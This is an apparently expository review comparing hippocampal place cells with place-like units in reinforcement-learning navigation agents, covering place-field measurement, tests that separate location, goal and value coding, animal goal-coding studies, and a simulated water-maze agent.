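# Place-like and goal-tracking units in artificial navigation agents, compared with hippocampal place cells

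## Place cells, navigation agents and the tests of a comparison

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe. Each one fires mainly when an animal is in one or a few parts of its environment, called the cell's place fields. Neuroscientists have found place cells in rodents, bats, monkeys and humans, and many regard them as part of a cognitive map, an internal representation of space that lets an animal head for a spot it cannot see.

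Artificial agents that learn to navigate simulated mazes sometimes develop units that resemble place cells. Such a unit, a single element of the agent's network, becomes active in one corner of the maze and stays near zero elsewhere. On a plot, it can be hard to tell apart from a place cell, but several quite different processes would produce the same plot, and most of them have little to do with a map.

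### The discovery of place cells

In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) described 76 cells they recorded in the hippocampus and the adjoining dentate gyrus of 23 rats. Each rat moved around a raised platform of 24 by 36 centimetres, with a white curtain on three sides and the laboratory in view on the fourth, while the experimenters tried smells, clicks, moving lights and touches. Eight cells fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing in a particular direction. Among the others, 21 followed the animal's movements and 14 its arousal or attention, and the experimenters found no consistent trigger for 31.

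This evidence was thin by later standards. The clearest of the eight cells fired only while a hand held the rat down at certain positions on the platform, and it stopped firing when the lights went out. Three others also needed some stimulus in addition to the right position. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky rotated the platform, switched off noisy equipment and blocked parts of the view to find which cue determined where each cell fired, but they mostly failed. They suspected that each cell relied on several cues and could still fire without any one of them.

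From this they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial reference map. They argued that a rat without the map could not travel to a place from wherever it happened to be, and would have to rely on rules such as turning left at the junction or following an odour. Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber (2020), in *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish between approaching a cue that marks the goal, repeating a fixed sequence of actions, and consulting an internal map. The map is allocentric, meaning that it describes positions relative to the outside world. An egocentric description, such as "ahead and to the left", is relative to the navigator's own body. An artificial agent that reliably reaches its goal may be using any of these strategies, so good navigation alone is not evidence of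 a map.

Automatic tracking showed much more clearly where the cells fired. In *Spatial firing patterns of hippocampal complex-spike cells in a fixed environment*, Muller, Kubie and Ranck (1987) tracked the rat with a television camera and a computer while they recorded single cells, and found many that fired rapidly only in a limited part of the apparatus. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, by Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, describes one such cell, recorded while a rat foraged for scattered food pellets in a cylinder 76 centimetres across. The cell fired more than ten times a second inside one small region, compared with an average of about 1.3 times a second over the whole session, and which way the rat faced made almost no difference.

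*Interactions between location and task affect the spatial and directional firing* reports that place fields were more directional on a maze with radiating arms than on an open platform. On the platform, they were more directional when the rat went to fixed feeding spots in a stereotyped way than when the food was scattered, and about a third of the cells changed their firing location when the task changed. Where a hippocampal place cell fires can therefore depend on what the animal is doing, so an artificial unit should not have to fire at the same place whatever the agent is doing.

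### Measuring a place field

A raw plot of where a cell fired can mislead, because animals spend more time in some places than in others. Suppose a rat spends 60 seconds in a corner and 10 seconds in the middle of the floor, and a cell fires once a second wherever the rat is. The plot will show 60 spikes in the corner and 10 in the middle, so the cell will falsely appear to have a place field in the corner.

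Experimenters therefore divide the floor into small square bins. For each bin, they divide the number of spikes by the time the animal spent there to get a firing rate. The same procedure produces an activity map for a unit in an artificial network, using the unit's average activation in each bin instead of a firing rate.

Most laboratories also smooth the map, so that the estimate for a bin with little data draws on neighbouring bins. Grieves (2023), in *Estimating neuronal firing density*, describes the usual method, which is to smooth the map of spikes and the map of time spent, then divide the first by the second. Smoothing can put invented values into bins the animal never entered, and one remedy is to require a minimum time per bin. To test how much such choices matter, Grieves simulated cells whose true fields he knew and compared several ways of making the map. Based on the results,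 he recommends plain binning with smoothing for most cases, though he notes that experimenters usually choose the bin size and amount of smoothing by eye.

The next step is to put a number on how much the map varies. The standard measure is spatial information, for which Skaggs and colleagues derived the formula. In bits per spike it is

I = Σ p_i (r_i / r) log2 (r_i / r)

where the sum runs over all bins, p_i is the share of time the animal spent in bin i, r_i is the cell's firing rate in that bin, and r is its average rate over the whole session, so that r = Σ p_i r_i.

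If a rat spends equal time in each of the four bins of a floor, every p_i is 1/4. A cell that fires 4 times a second in one bin and never in the others has an average rate r of 1 spike per second. For the active bin, r_i / r is 4 and log2 of 4 is 2, so the term is 1/4 × 4 × 2 = 2. The silent bins contribute nothing, so the total is 2 bits per spike. Someone who hears one spike can narrow the rat's position from four possibilities to one, which would otherwise take two yes-or-no questions.

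Background firing lowers the score quickly. If the same cell also fires once a second in each of the other three bins, the average rate becomes 1.75. The active bin then contributes about 0.68 and the other three together subtract about 0.35, so the total drops to roughly 0.34 bits, even though the field is still obvious on a plot. For the cell in the cylinder, Skaggs and colleagues calculated 1.82 bits per spike about location and only 0.37 about head direction. Location and direction together gave 1.92, hardly more than location alone, so they concluded that the cell had no detectable directional preference.

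The formula can be applied to artificial units, but it requires rates of zero or more, and in many networks a unit's activation can be negative. Adding a constant to make every value zero or more changes the score, just as background firing did in the example. Units in most of these networks also do not emit spikes, so "bits per spike" only measures how peaked the map is, and comparing the score with one from a rat is less meaningful than it appears.

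Even a cell whose firing is unrelated to location scores above zero, because its spikes are never spread perfectly evenly across space in a finite recording. Smaller bins make this bias worse. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* reports that uncorrected spatial information kept rising as the bins shrank, in both real and shuffled data. Experimenters therefore use a shuffle test. They shift the whole spike train in time relative to the animal's path, which keeps the rhythm of the firing but breaks its link with location, and then recalculate the score. Skaggs and colleagues did this 100 times per cell and accepted a cell if its real score was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

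*Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns* uses a more recent method, with bins of 7 by 7 centimetres, 1,000 shuffles and smoothing over about 11 centimetres. A neuron counts as a place cell if it scores above 99 per cent of its own shuffled values and its average and peak firing rates both exceed set minimums.

Laboratories' criteria for identifying place cells differ enough to affect any count. Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, list rodent studies that use a threshold of 0.25 bits of spatial information per spike, others that use 0.5, and many that rely on shuffles or on a field's stability over the session. They then reanalysed recordings from four rats on a straight track, using shuffle tests on two measures: spatial information, which favours neurons with a high peak firing rate and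 a low average, and an analysis of variance, which favours firing patterns that repeat from trial to trial. Both tests classified 69.4 per cent of neurons as spatially tuned, the analysis of variance alone identified another 14.1 per cent, and spatial information alone another 4.6 per cent. In human recordings, 10.1 per cent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.25 bits per spike and only 0.34 per cent passed 0.5. A claim that some percentage of an agent's units are "place cells" therefore means little without the criterion used to identify them.

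A place field is also specific to an environment. Remapping occurs when a change in the environment or the task alters which place cells are active, where they fire or how strongly they fire. For instance, Skaggs and colleagues compared the fields of 50 cells in two cylinders of the same shape, one with visual cues on its own wall and the other with cues on the far walls of the room. They found no discernible relation between the cells' fields in one cylinder and their fields in the other.

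### What a navigation agent consists of

Artificial navigation agents are programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, usually an image, and selects an action, such as stepping forward or turning. The simulator then returns a new observation and a reward, a number set by the designer, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent receives no map and, in the more interesting cases, no coordinates for its own position.

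An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a forecast of future reward that gives later rewards less weight. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 if it is two steps ahead and about 0.12 if it is twenty steps ahead. In a maze with a single goal, an accurate value estimate therefore rises along every path towards the goal and is highest next to it. Some agents choose actions without a separate policy, by estimating the value of each available action and taking the one with the highest estimate.

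In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers takes in an image and outputs an action or value. Researchers look for place-like units in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Training changes the strengths of the connections, so a hidden unit comes to respond to whatever helps the output, without anyone assigning it a meaning.

Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one time step to the next and compute each new state from the old state and the current observation. A network without such a state computes everything from the current image, so if two corners of a room look identical, its units must respond identically in both. A recurrent network can respond differently in the two corners because its state also depends on how the agent reached them. Any place-like unit in a network without memory is therefore responding to views, which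 may all be from the same location or may only show the same wall.

The kind of image the network receives matters just as much. A first-person view is what a camera on the agent's head would record. It changes whenever the agent turns and does not show the agent's position directly, so if the network works out position, it must do so from the look of the surroundings. A top-down picture shows the whole maze with the agent drawn in it, so the input already contains position in allocentric form. A unit that is active when the agent is in the top right corner need only detect a mark in the top right of the picture. Such a unit would easily pass the spatial information test, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how an animal works out where it is.

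Diekmann, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023) present *CoBeL-RL*, software for running animal-style experiments on artificial agents, and demonstrate it on an agent that had to find an unmarked goal from random starting positions. To make activity maps, they placed the agent at every point of a 25 by 25 grid, in six headings at each point, and recorded the units in the layer just before the output. This sampled every location equally, so the maps did not need the correction for time spent in each place that rat recordings do. They repeated this every 800 trials and found that the number of place-like units grew during training.

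This method does not work for recurrent agents, because placing one directly on a grid point deprives it of the history its internal state depends on. Maps for such agents have to come from actual journeys. Also, because the goal in the demonstration did not move, the growing number of place-like units might reflect either better knowledge of the room or more units that respond to nearness to the goal.

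### One unit in the goal corner

Suppose an agent with a first-person view learns to reach a hidden goal from anywhere in a square room. Each wall has a different pattern, and the goal is always in the north-east corner. After training, one of the agent's hidden units is active only in that corner.

The unit is place-like, meaning only that its activity concentrates in one region of the environment, whatever the mechanism. It might respond to the location itself and stay active in the corner whatever happened to the goal, which would make it most like a place cell. It might instead be a goal-tracking unit, whose activity would follow the goal to a new position, or a goal-vector unit, which responds to the direction or distance from the agent to the goal. It might carry a value signal, which rises with expected future reward, or respond to the sight of two particular wall patterns meeting.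 The corner might also stand out only because the agent spends so much time there.

When the goal stays in place, all six readings predict similar activity maps. The table shows what each reading predicts under five manipulations that help distinguish them. A manipulation can distinguish two readings if their rows differ in its column.

| Reading | Move the goal to the centre | Turn the agent on the spot | Change the patterns on the two walls | Change the route and even out the visits | Remove the reward |
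|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location itself | Stays in the corner | No change | Stays, if other cues fix the position | No change | No change |
| Goal-tracking | Moves to the centre | No change | No change while the agent can still locate the goal | No change | Stays with a goal that remains visible |
| Goal-vector | Shifts with the goal, to one side of it or to a ring around it | Changes if the tuning is egocentric | As for goal-tracking | No change | As for goal-tracking |
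| Value signal | New peak at the centre | Little change | No change while the agent can still locate the goal | Little change | Fades |
| View of two walls | Stays in the corner | Stops when the agent faces away | Disappears, or follows the patterns | Depends on which way the new route faces | No change |
| Time spent | Follows the agent's new habits | No change | No change | Fades | Fades as visits become rare |

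To test whether a unit tracks only nearness to the goal or also the goal's direction, it is better to move the goal to the centre of the room than to another corner. An agent can approach a goal in the north-east corner only from the south and west, so a unit for "the goal is near" and a unit for "the goal is near and to the north-east" have almost the same map. When the goal is in the centre, the first unit is active on every side of it and the second only to the south-west.

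Goal-tracking and value are the hardest pair to separate, because in many of these tasks the goal is only the place where reward arrives, so removing the reward removes the goal. One solution is to use a visible goal object, which can stay in the room after the reward is removed. Another is to put a barrier next to the goal. Just behind the barrier, the goal is close in a straight line but many steps away, so a value signal should be low while a unit tuned to straight-line distance should be highly active.

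A problem specific to artificial agents is that moving the goal or removing the reward may not test anything. The network's connections stop changing when training ends. If the network also has no memory and the goal is invisible, neither manipulation changes the image, so neither changes the activity of any unit. A unit that "stays in the old corner" under these conditions has not passed a test, because it could not have responded differently. The manipulations can affect units only if training continues, the goal is visible, or the network has a recurrent state that can register what the agent has found on this visit.

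Animal experiments show how to test whether an agent's units respond to location or to the view of the wall patterns. Muller and Kubie (1987), in *The Effects of Changes in the Environment on the Spatial Firing*, recorded place cells in a grey cylinder with one white card on the wall. When they turned the cylinder and its card by 90 degrees, the fields turned by the same amount in 14 of 15 repetitions. When they removed the card, the fields kept their size, shape and distance from the centre, and only their angle became unpredictable. A cell that simply detected the card would have stopped firing. Rotating all the patterns around an agent is a weak experiment, because a response to location and a response to the view would both turn with them. Removing or swapping the patterns is more informative.

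Dividing by the time an agent spends in each place corrects the error in the map, but it does not remove the effect of that time on learning. An agent that spends most of its training in one corner sees many more images from there, and more of its network's units may come to represent that corner for this reason alone. Ruling this out requires changing how the agent moves during training, for example by making it cross the whole room on the way to each goal.

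### Seven tests

The question of whether a unit resembles a place cell can be divided into seven narrower tests, and a unit that passes one may fail the next.

1. The activity concentrates in one region after correction for the time spent in each location. A good score against shuffled data does not settle this by itself, since a gentle slope of activity across the whole room can beat every shuffle without forming a field. The shape of the map needs checking too.

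2. The active region stays the same across headings and routes. The fair standard of comparison is a place cell in a similar task, because rats on fixed routes have directional fields as well. A unit can pass and still be a value signal, which barely depends on which way the agent faces.

3. The activity is separable from the goal and from value: it stays where it is when the goal moves or the reward changes, under conditions in which it could have moved. Some real place cells respond to goals, so a whole population need not pass without exception.

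4. The activity is absent, or weaker, in an untrained network of the same design. Neighbouring positions give similar images, and even random connections turn similar images into similar activations, so some units will look place-like before any learning. Where an untrained network does as well, the credit belongs to the images and the architecture.

5. The activity changes between environments as that of place cells does. A unit that learning has shaped may still be active in the north-east corner of every room the agent enters, whereas many place cells fall silent or fire somewhere unrelated.

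6. The agent's behaviour depends on the unit. A decoder, or probe, is a separate model trained to read a quantity such as position from the network's activity, and its success proves only that the information is present. Ablation, which silences or scrambles chosen units to see whether behaviour changes, is the direct test. In animals the classic evidence is coarser. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky started from the fact that rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes, but such damage destroys much more than place cells.

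7. A similar mechanism produces the activity. Two systems can arrive at the same map from different inputs and by different kinds of learning, even if both then rely on it. Bermudez-Contreras and colleagues associate the hippocampus with fast learning, sometimes from a single experience. They associate slow, incremental learning from reward with the striatum, a different part of the brain, and with egocentric navigation. Most deep reinforcement-learning agents learn in that slow, incremental way, so on this test an agent full of place-like units may have more in common with the striatum than with the hippocampus.

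## How the hippocampus represents goals

The hippocampus responds to goals in several ways, so real place cells do not offer a simple standard for judging how an agent's unit responds when the goal moves. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* lists four: place fields that gather at the goal, place cells whose firing elsewhere depends on whether the animal is heading for the goal, cells dedicated to the goal, and cells tuned to the goal's direction or distance. According to the review, all of these responses are hard to measure because animals move differently once they have a goal.

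### Place fields that gather at a goal

Hollup, Molden and colleagues (2001), in *Accumulation of Hippocampal Place Fields at the Goal Location*, recorded from rats as they swam around a ring-shaped pool to find an underwater platform that was always hidden in the same spot. Place fields tended to accumulate near the platform, even on test trials when the rats could not immediately escape there. In a review, Moser and Paulsen report that more than twice as many cells had their peak activity around the missing platform's location as in equally large areas elsewhere in the pool.

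Rats that had trained with the platform in varying positions showed no such gathering of fields, so the pool and swimming cannot explain it. Swimming speed and direction did not explain it either. Individual fields had the same shape and sensitivity to direction whichever way the rats had trained, so the gathering is a property of the population. A single cell with a field at the platform might have had its field there anyway, and the same is true of a single unit in the goal corner of an agent's room.

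Place fields can also gather at goals within a day. Rats learned the positions of three hidden rewards over 40 trials on a cheeseboard maze, a board with many small food wells. The experimenters chose new positions every day. They recorded from two subregions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. CA1 receives input from CA3 and sends signals to other parts of the brain. Before the day's learning, about 9 per cent of CA1 place cells had fields centred at one of that day's reward sites. Two hours after learning, with no food on the board, about 20 per cent did. The share in CA3 hardly changed.

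Rats spend a lot of time where they find food, so the experimenters ran a second version in which visible cues marked the baited wells. The rats ate as many rewards, followed similarly fixed paths and spent a similar amount of time at the wells, but they didn't need to memorise the sites, and later tests showed that they hadn't. The CA1 fields did not gather at the wells, so reward and time spent at a site were not enough to produce the effect.

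When rats were given a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to strengthen, place fields still gathered at the goal sites as the rats learned them. Two hours later, the new pattern had largely gone and the rats no longer remembered the sites. In undrugged rats, the share of fields at the goals by the end of learning correlated positively (0.51) with later memory of the sites. Neither result proves that the rats used those cells to find the food.

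*Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* (2026) reports recordings from five rats on a similar board with two hidden rewards that changed daily. The rats made most of their improvement in about the first ten trials, and single neurons again reorganised in relation to the new goals.

### Cells that move with the reward

When place fields cluster at a goal, the additional cells might represent the location or the reward itself. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, distinguished the two by moving the reward. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and received a drop of water either 366 or 166 centimetres from the start. The reward location alternated in blocks, while the wall patterns stayed the same. The experimenters used a microscope to record fluorescence from thousands of neurons in CA1 and the subiculum, another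 output region of the hippocampal formation, as the cells became active.

Of 19,618 cells in six mice, 3,842 had a field under both reward positions. In most of these cells, the field stayed at the same point in the corridor or moved to an apparently random one. Another 4.2 per cent of the 3,842 (0.8 per cent of all the cells) were active near the reward wherever it was. About a third of this group fired before the reward in both positions, so the water cannot have triggered them. The wall patterns cannot have triggered them either, because they differed between the two places.

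Five other mice alternated between two corridors with different walls. Place cells remapped at random, as expected, while cells that fired near the reward in one corridor tended to fire near it in the other. Gauthier and Tank modelled the data as a mixture of two possibilities, in which the hippocampus either picks reward cells at random in each corridor or keeps the same ones. In the fit, the cells that stayed the same accounted for the whole surplus of fields near the reward. Reward cells with a field in both corridors made up 4.4 per cent of the cells recorded in CA1 and 5.7 per cent of those in the subiculum. A unit in an artificial agent that was active at the goal in every maze would not remap like a place cell, but it would resemble this small population of hippocampal neurons.

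Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, found a larger group of cells whose firing shifts with the reward, and many of these cells fire far from it. Eleven mice ran one way along a 450-centimetre virtual track and licked for sugar water in an unmarked 50-centimetre zone. On seven of the fourteen days, the experimenters moved the zone after the first 30 laps. They imaged 954 cells per session on average, and about half met their criterion for place cells.

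When the reward zone moved within the same virtual environment, about 21 per cent of the place cells kept their field at the same point on the track. Across all seven moves, another 16 per cent on average kept their field at the same position relative to the reward. For example, a cell that had fired a metre past the old reward zone would now fire a metre past the new one. These cells kept their firing order after the move in 75 of 77 sessions. A decoder trained before the move to read the mouse's position relative to the reward still beat chance afterwards if it used these cells, but not if it used the ones tied to the track.

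These cells do not signal value in the usual sense. Expected reward rises steadily as the mouse approaches the zone, whereas a cell that fires only at one metre from the zone falls silent as the mouse gets closer. Running speed is harder to rule out, because the mice slowed down as they approached the zone. Sosa and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each cell's activity from position, speed, licking and reward. Among the reward-relative cells that the model fitted well, position relative to the reward was the best predictor for 33 per cent, speed for 21 per cent and position on the track for 18 per cent. Counting only cells for which position relative to the reward was the best or second-best predictor reduces the reward-relative group from 16 to about 9 per cent of place cells.

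The two mouse experiments led to different conclusions about whether these cells form a fixed class. Gauthier and Tank argued for a dedicated population, but Sosa and colleagues saw cells join and leave the reward-relative group from one switch day to the next, and the two fields of a single cell could move independently. Timescale may explain part of the difference, since Gauthier and Tank compared blocks within a session and Sosa and colleagues followed cells over two weeks. Location in the hippocampus may matter too. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus*, which also used mice, reports that different cells in dorsal CA1 anticipated the reward each time it moved, while in intermediate CA1, further along the length of the hippocampus, the same cells anticipated several reward locations. Recordings from rats that performed five tasks in a row suggest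 there is no sharp boundary between place cells and reward cells, since CA1 cells ranged continuously from place cells insensitive to reward to cells that fired only at correct, rewarded feeders.

Hippocampal activity also depends on how long an animal has trained. In one study, mice learned a demanding reward task over several weeks, and their hippocampal activity gradually came to predict the reward (abstract quoted in Neuroscience News).

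### Direction and distance to the goal

On a one-way track, an animal's position, its distance from the reward and its stage in the task all change together. Open spaces separate these variables, because an animal can be a metre from the goal on any side of it and facing any way. Sarel and colleagues reported in 2017 that some hippocampal neurons in flying bats were tuned to the direction of the goal relative to the bat's heading, and some to its distance. Many of the direction cells kept their tuning when the bat could not see the goal. *Hippocampal CA1 activity correlated with the distance to the goal* reported this correlation in three rats that searched an arena 80 centimetres square for food.

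Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, point out that animals usually head for the goal whenever they can, so earlier work on goal direction revealed little about how a cell fires when the animal faces another way. The honeycomb maze they used avoids this problem. The rat waits on one of many platforms until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto one of the two, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. While it waits, it looks around in every direction from the edge of its platform.

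The experimenters recorded 456 CA1 place cells in five rats. For 142 of them (31 per cent), firing depended on the rat's bearing to a particular point, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a convergence sink. If an arrow at each spot in the maze shows the average direction the rat faced when the cell fired there, the arrows for a typical cell of this kind all point towards the sink. Some cells instead fired most when their sink was to one side of the rat or behind it. The sinks lay all over the maze and beyond its edge, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal.

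Four of the rats then learned a new goal within a single session, and the sinks regrouped around it, mostly because cells lost or gained a sink. Only 28 cells had a sink both before and after the move, and 64 per cent of those sinks shifted towards the new goal. The place fields of the same population shifted only slightly. A standard activity map averages over all the directions an animal faces, so it would have shown little effect of moving the goal, even though the cells' directional firing had reorganised. Researchers who looked only at the activity map of an agent's unit could miss a similar change.

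The sinks also depended on the task. When the rats foraged for scattered food on the same maze with all the platforms raised, only 13 per cent of place cells had a sink, and the sinks did not cluster around the former goal. Ormond and O'Keefe also found that, during navigation, these cells fired less in the goal's direction just before a rat chose the wrong platform. This is consistent with the rats relying on the signal, but a lapse of attention could also have caused both the weaker firing and the mistake.

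### A task in which the value of the goal made no difference

In most of these experiments the goal is also the place where the animal eats or drinks. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019) separated the goal from the place of eating in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*. Six rats moved around a circular arena 76 centimetres across with two unmarked goal zones. When a rat waited in either zone for two seconds, an overhead dispenser dropped a food pellet, which rolled to an unpredictable spot. In some sessions each zone was worth one pellet, while in others one zone was worth three or none. The rats spent more time in the better zone, so they clearly kept track of the difference.

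The place cells did not consistently respond to changes in goal value. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 104 of them in CA1 and CA3, and the firing maps were as stable across a change in value as without one, with an average correlation of 0.69 in both cases. Cells with a field on a goal zone fired about as much when that zone had the higher value as when it had the lower. In the three-pellet sessions, a quarter of the cells changed their firing at a goal at least once when its value changed, but none of the 29 cells that the team could test repeatedly did so consistently.

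The cells also responded to the goals while the rats waited in them. Cells whose fields lay elsewhere fired at a median of 0.33 spikes per second in the left goal zone, compared with 0.10 in its control zone, and 0.22 in the right goal zone, compared with 0.12 in its control zone. This firing built up during the second half of the wait, and its rate did not detectably vary with the zone's value in pellets.

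Duvelle and colleagues also found no significant clustering of fields at the goals, but here the evidence is weaker. Of the 34 fields centred in either a goal zone or a control zone of equal size, 22 were in goal zones. This ratio of nearly two to one is close to that in the ring-shaped pool, and it was not significant partly because there were so few fields. When all 134 fields were assigned to the nearest zone, only 56 per cent went to goal zones. The recordings may also have contained too few reward cells to detect. They included 157 pyramidal cells, the hippocampus's main type of neuron. About one of these would be expected to be a reward cell at the 0.8 per cent found when the reward moved within one virtual corridor, and about seven at the 4.4 per cent found in CA1 across two corridors.

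Duvelle and colleagues compared their task with earlier ones and found a rough pattern. Place fields tend to gather at the goal when animals repeat the same paths, receive the reward at the goal itself and, in some cases, face something new. They tend not to gather there when there are many routes to the goal, when the food appears somewhere else, or when trips to the goal alternate with foraging. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports another rat experiment that fits this pattern. The rats went to a food well that stayed in one place during a session and to others chosen at random. They learned the fixed well within about six trials, yet fields did not gather there. Instead, the goal was represented in ripples, which are short bursts of fast, synchronised activity.

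The cheeseboard results fit this explanation less well. The rats followed fixed paths to food at the goal even in the version with visible cues, yet no fields gathered at the goal in that version. The need to remember the sites seems to have mattered on that board. But Duvelle and colleagues' rats also had to remember where their zones were, so memory alone cannot be the deciding factor either. One remaining difference is that the cheeseboard rats learned new sites every day, while Duvelle and colleagues' rats had practised with the same two zones for about six weeks. No experiment has varied all of these factors together, so the explanation remains a guess.

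The result about value may also be specific to the dorsal hippocampus of rats. *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* describes an experiment in which Rolls and Xiang recorded from macaques that touched locations in scenes on a screen to get juice. Of 312 hippocampal neurons, 18 per cent responded more to the location of the preferred juice and 5 per cent to the location of the less preferred juice. When the experimenters swapped the juices, 60 per cent of the 44 neurons tested switched to the new location. The review notes that the front of the primate hippocampus, which corresponds to the ventral end in rodents, receives input from brain regions that process reward. The monkeys also viewed places without travelling to them, so species, region and task all differ from the rat experiment.

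### A predictive account of place fields

In 2017 Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that a place cell's firing does not stand for where the animal is now. Instead, the firing rate would stand for how often the animal can expect to visit the cell's own place in the near future, with later visits counting for less. The theory uses a quantity from reinforcement learning called the successor representation:

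M(s, j) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = j | s_0 = s)

Here s is the animal's current place, j is the cell's own place, and the sum runs over all time steps t from the present (t = 0) onward. P is the probability that the animal will be at j after t steps, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1.

In a simple example, a rat walks along a corridor of five places, numbered from left to right. It always moves right, one place per step, and stops at the end. With a discount of 0.8 per step, the cell for place 4 has the value 1 when the rat is there, because the current visit is not discounted. The cell's value is 0.8 when the rat is at place 3, one step away, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 at place 2, and 0.512 at place 1. At place 5 it is 0, because the rat will not return to place 4.

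| Value of the cell for place 4 when the rat is at | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat walks steadily | 0.512 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Rat has an even chance of staying at place 4 on each step | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0 |

The place field stretches backwards along the rat's path. If the rat wandered in both directions, the field would spread to both sides, so the theory explains how an animal's habits can shape its place fields.

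The first row of numbers is also the value signal for a reward of 1 at place 4. A reward three steps away is worth 0.512 now, as is a visit three steps away. A predictive place cell and a value signal can therefore have identical maps. If the reward moves to place 5 while the rat keeps walking as before, the value signal becomes 0.41, 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, but the predictive cell does not change because the formula for M does not include reward.

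Reward can still influence the cell by changing where the rat goes. In the second row of the table, the rat has an even chance of staying at place 4 on every step, perhaps because there is food there. The expected count of visits from place 4 is then 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ..., or about 1.67. The cell for the goal now peaks two-thirds higher than before, while the cells for the other four places still peak at 1. If an experimenter counted only cells that reached 1.2, they would find a single field in the corridor, at the goal.

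This explains why strong fields gather at the goal, but not why any cell's peak would move there. A rat starting anywhere else must first travel to place 4, and each step on the way reduces the count. Each cell's value is therefore highest at its own place, whatever the rat's habits. The theory could account for the extra peaks at the hidden platform if many cells there had fields too weak to detect before training, but not if clear fields elsewhere moved to the platform.

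Several recordings are harder to reconcile with the theory. On the cheeseboard, the rats followed similar paths and spent similar time at the wells in both versions of the task, so their expected visits should have been similar too. But fields gathered only when the sites were hidden. In the arena with two goal zones, the rats spent far more time in those zones than in the control zones, but place cells with fields there did not fire significantly more. On the one-way virtual track, moving the reward changed how long the mice lingered but not the order of the places, yet the fields of many cells moved by the same distance as the reward.

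The theory could still work if the cells predicted something other than places, such as "two steps after the last reward" or "facing the goal from the left". The same formula would then produce fields that shift with the reward. But the formula does not determine which of these descriptions the brain uses, and most of the explanation would come from that choice.

### No standard goal cell

The brain evidence therefore provides no single type of goal cell to compare with an agent's unit. A unit that keeps its field when the goal moves matches most of the place cells that had a field under both reward positions in the virtual corridor, excluding those that remapped at random. A unit that is active beside the goal in every maze matches about one in twenty of the cells that Gauthier and Tank recorded while mice switched between two corridors. A unit whose field stays a fixed distance from the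 reward has counterparts in mice on a one-way track, and a unit tuned to the direction of a goal has counterparts in bats and in rats on the honeycomb maze. For a unit that only becomes more active as expected reward rises, the dorsal hippocampus is probably the wrong comparison. Duvelle and colleagues point to the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, where other researchers have found reward signals.

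Any comparison must also match the task, since the same place cells had far fewer sinks when the rats foraged than when they navigated to a goal. For gathering, the natural control is to train a second agent with a goal that keeps moving, as in the ring-shaped pool, and see whether as many units still crowd into the corner. Cells that followed the reward or pointed towards a sink were always a minority, from under 1 per cent of all cells to about 31 per cent of place cells, so an agent in which nearly every spatial unit moved with the goal would not resemble any of these recordings.

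## Water-maze agents with a goal in one corner

In the Morris water maze, a standard test of spatial memory, a rat or mouse swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. Over repeated trials, it learns to use surrounding cues to reach the platform more directly. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) built a simple version for artificial agents and looked for place-like units in the agents' networks. The platform was always in the south-east corner, so a unit active there could be responding to the location, the goal, the expected reward, the view or the time spent.

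### The simulated pool

The pool is a square box with sides of 300 units, and the platform is an invisible square with sides of 20. At each step the agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), move forward 10 units or do nothing. It starts each episode at a random position and heading, at least 50 units from the centre of the platform. Reaching the platform earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 200 steps.

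The agent sees along 12 lines that fan out over 1 radian (about 57 degrees) in front of it. Each line returns the colour of the wall it hits and the distance to it, so an observation is a list of 24 numbers. Liu and Borisyuk trained agents in seven versions of the box but concentrated on one with walls of a single colour and a small poster on the north wall as the only landmark. An agent heading for the south-east corner usually has its back to the poster. It does best if it finds the poster, works out its own position, and then reaches the platform without turning to look again. This requires memory.

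The network starts with a recurrent layer, which provides memory. Its output feeds two branches, one for the policy and one for the value estimate, and every layer has 16 units. Liu and Borisyuk trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that repeatedly collects a batch of experience and adjusts the connections to make successful actions more likely. Each agent trained for 3 million steps.

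### Five kinds of route

Liu and Borisyuk sorted the agents' routes into five types. A "stuck" agent barely moves. A "circling" agent follows a loop at a fixed distance from the walls, which eventually crosses the platform. In "corner testing", the agent heads for a corner, typically the one most directly ahead, and corrects its course if the platform isn't there. "Indirect" routes reach the platform after a few detours, and "direct" routes go more or less straight to it. They labelled 100 to 200 examples of each type by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. The classifier labelled about 80 per cent of routes correctly, and over 90 per cent when it only had to separate the last three types, which they call spatial, from the first two.

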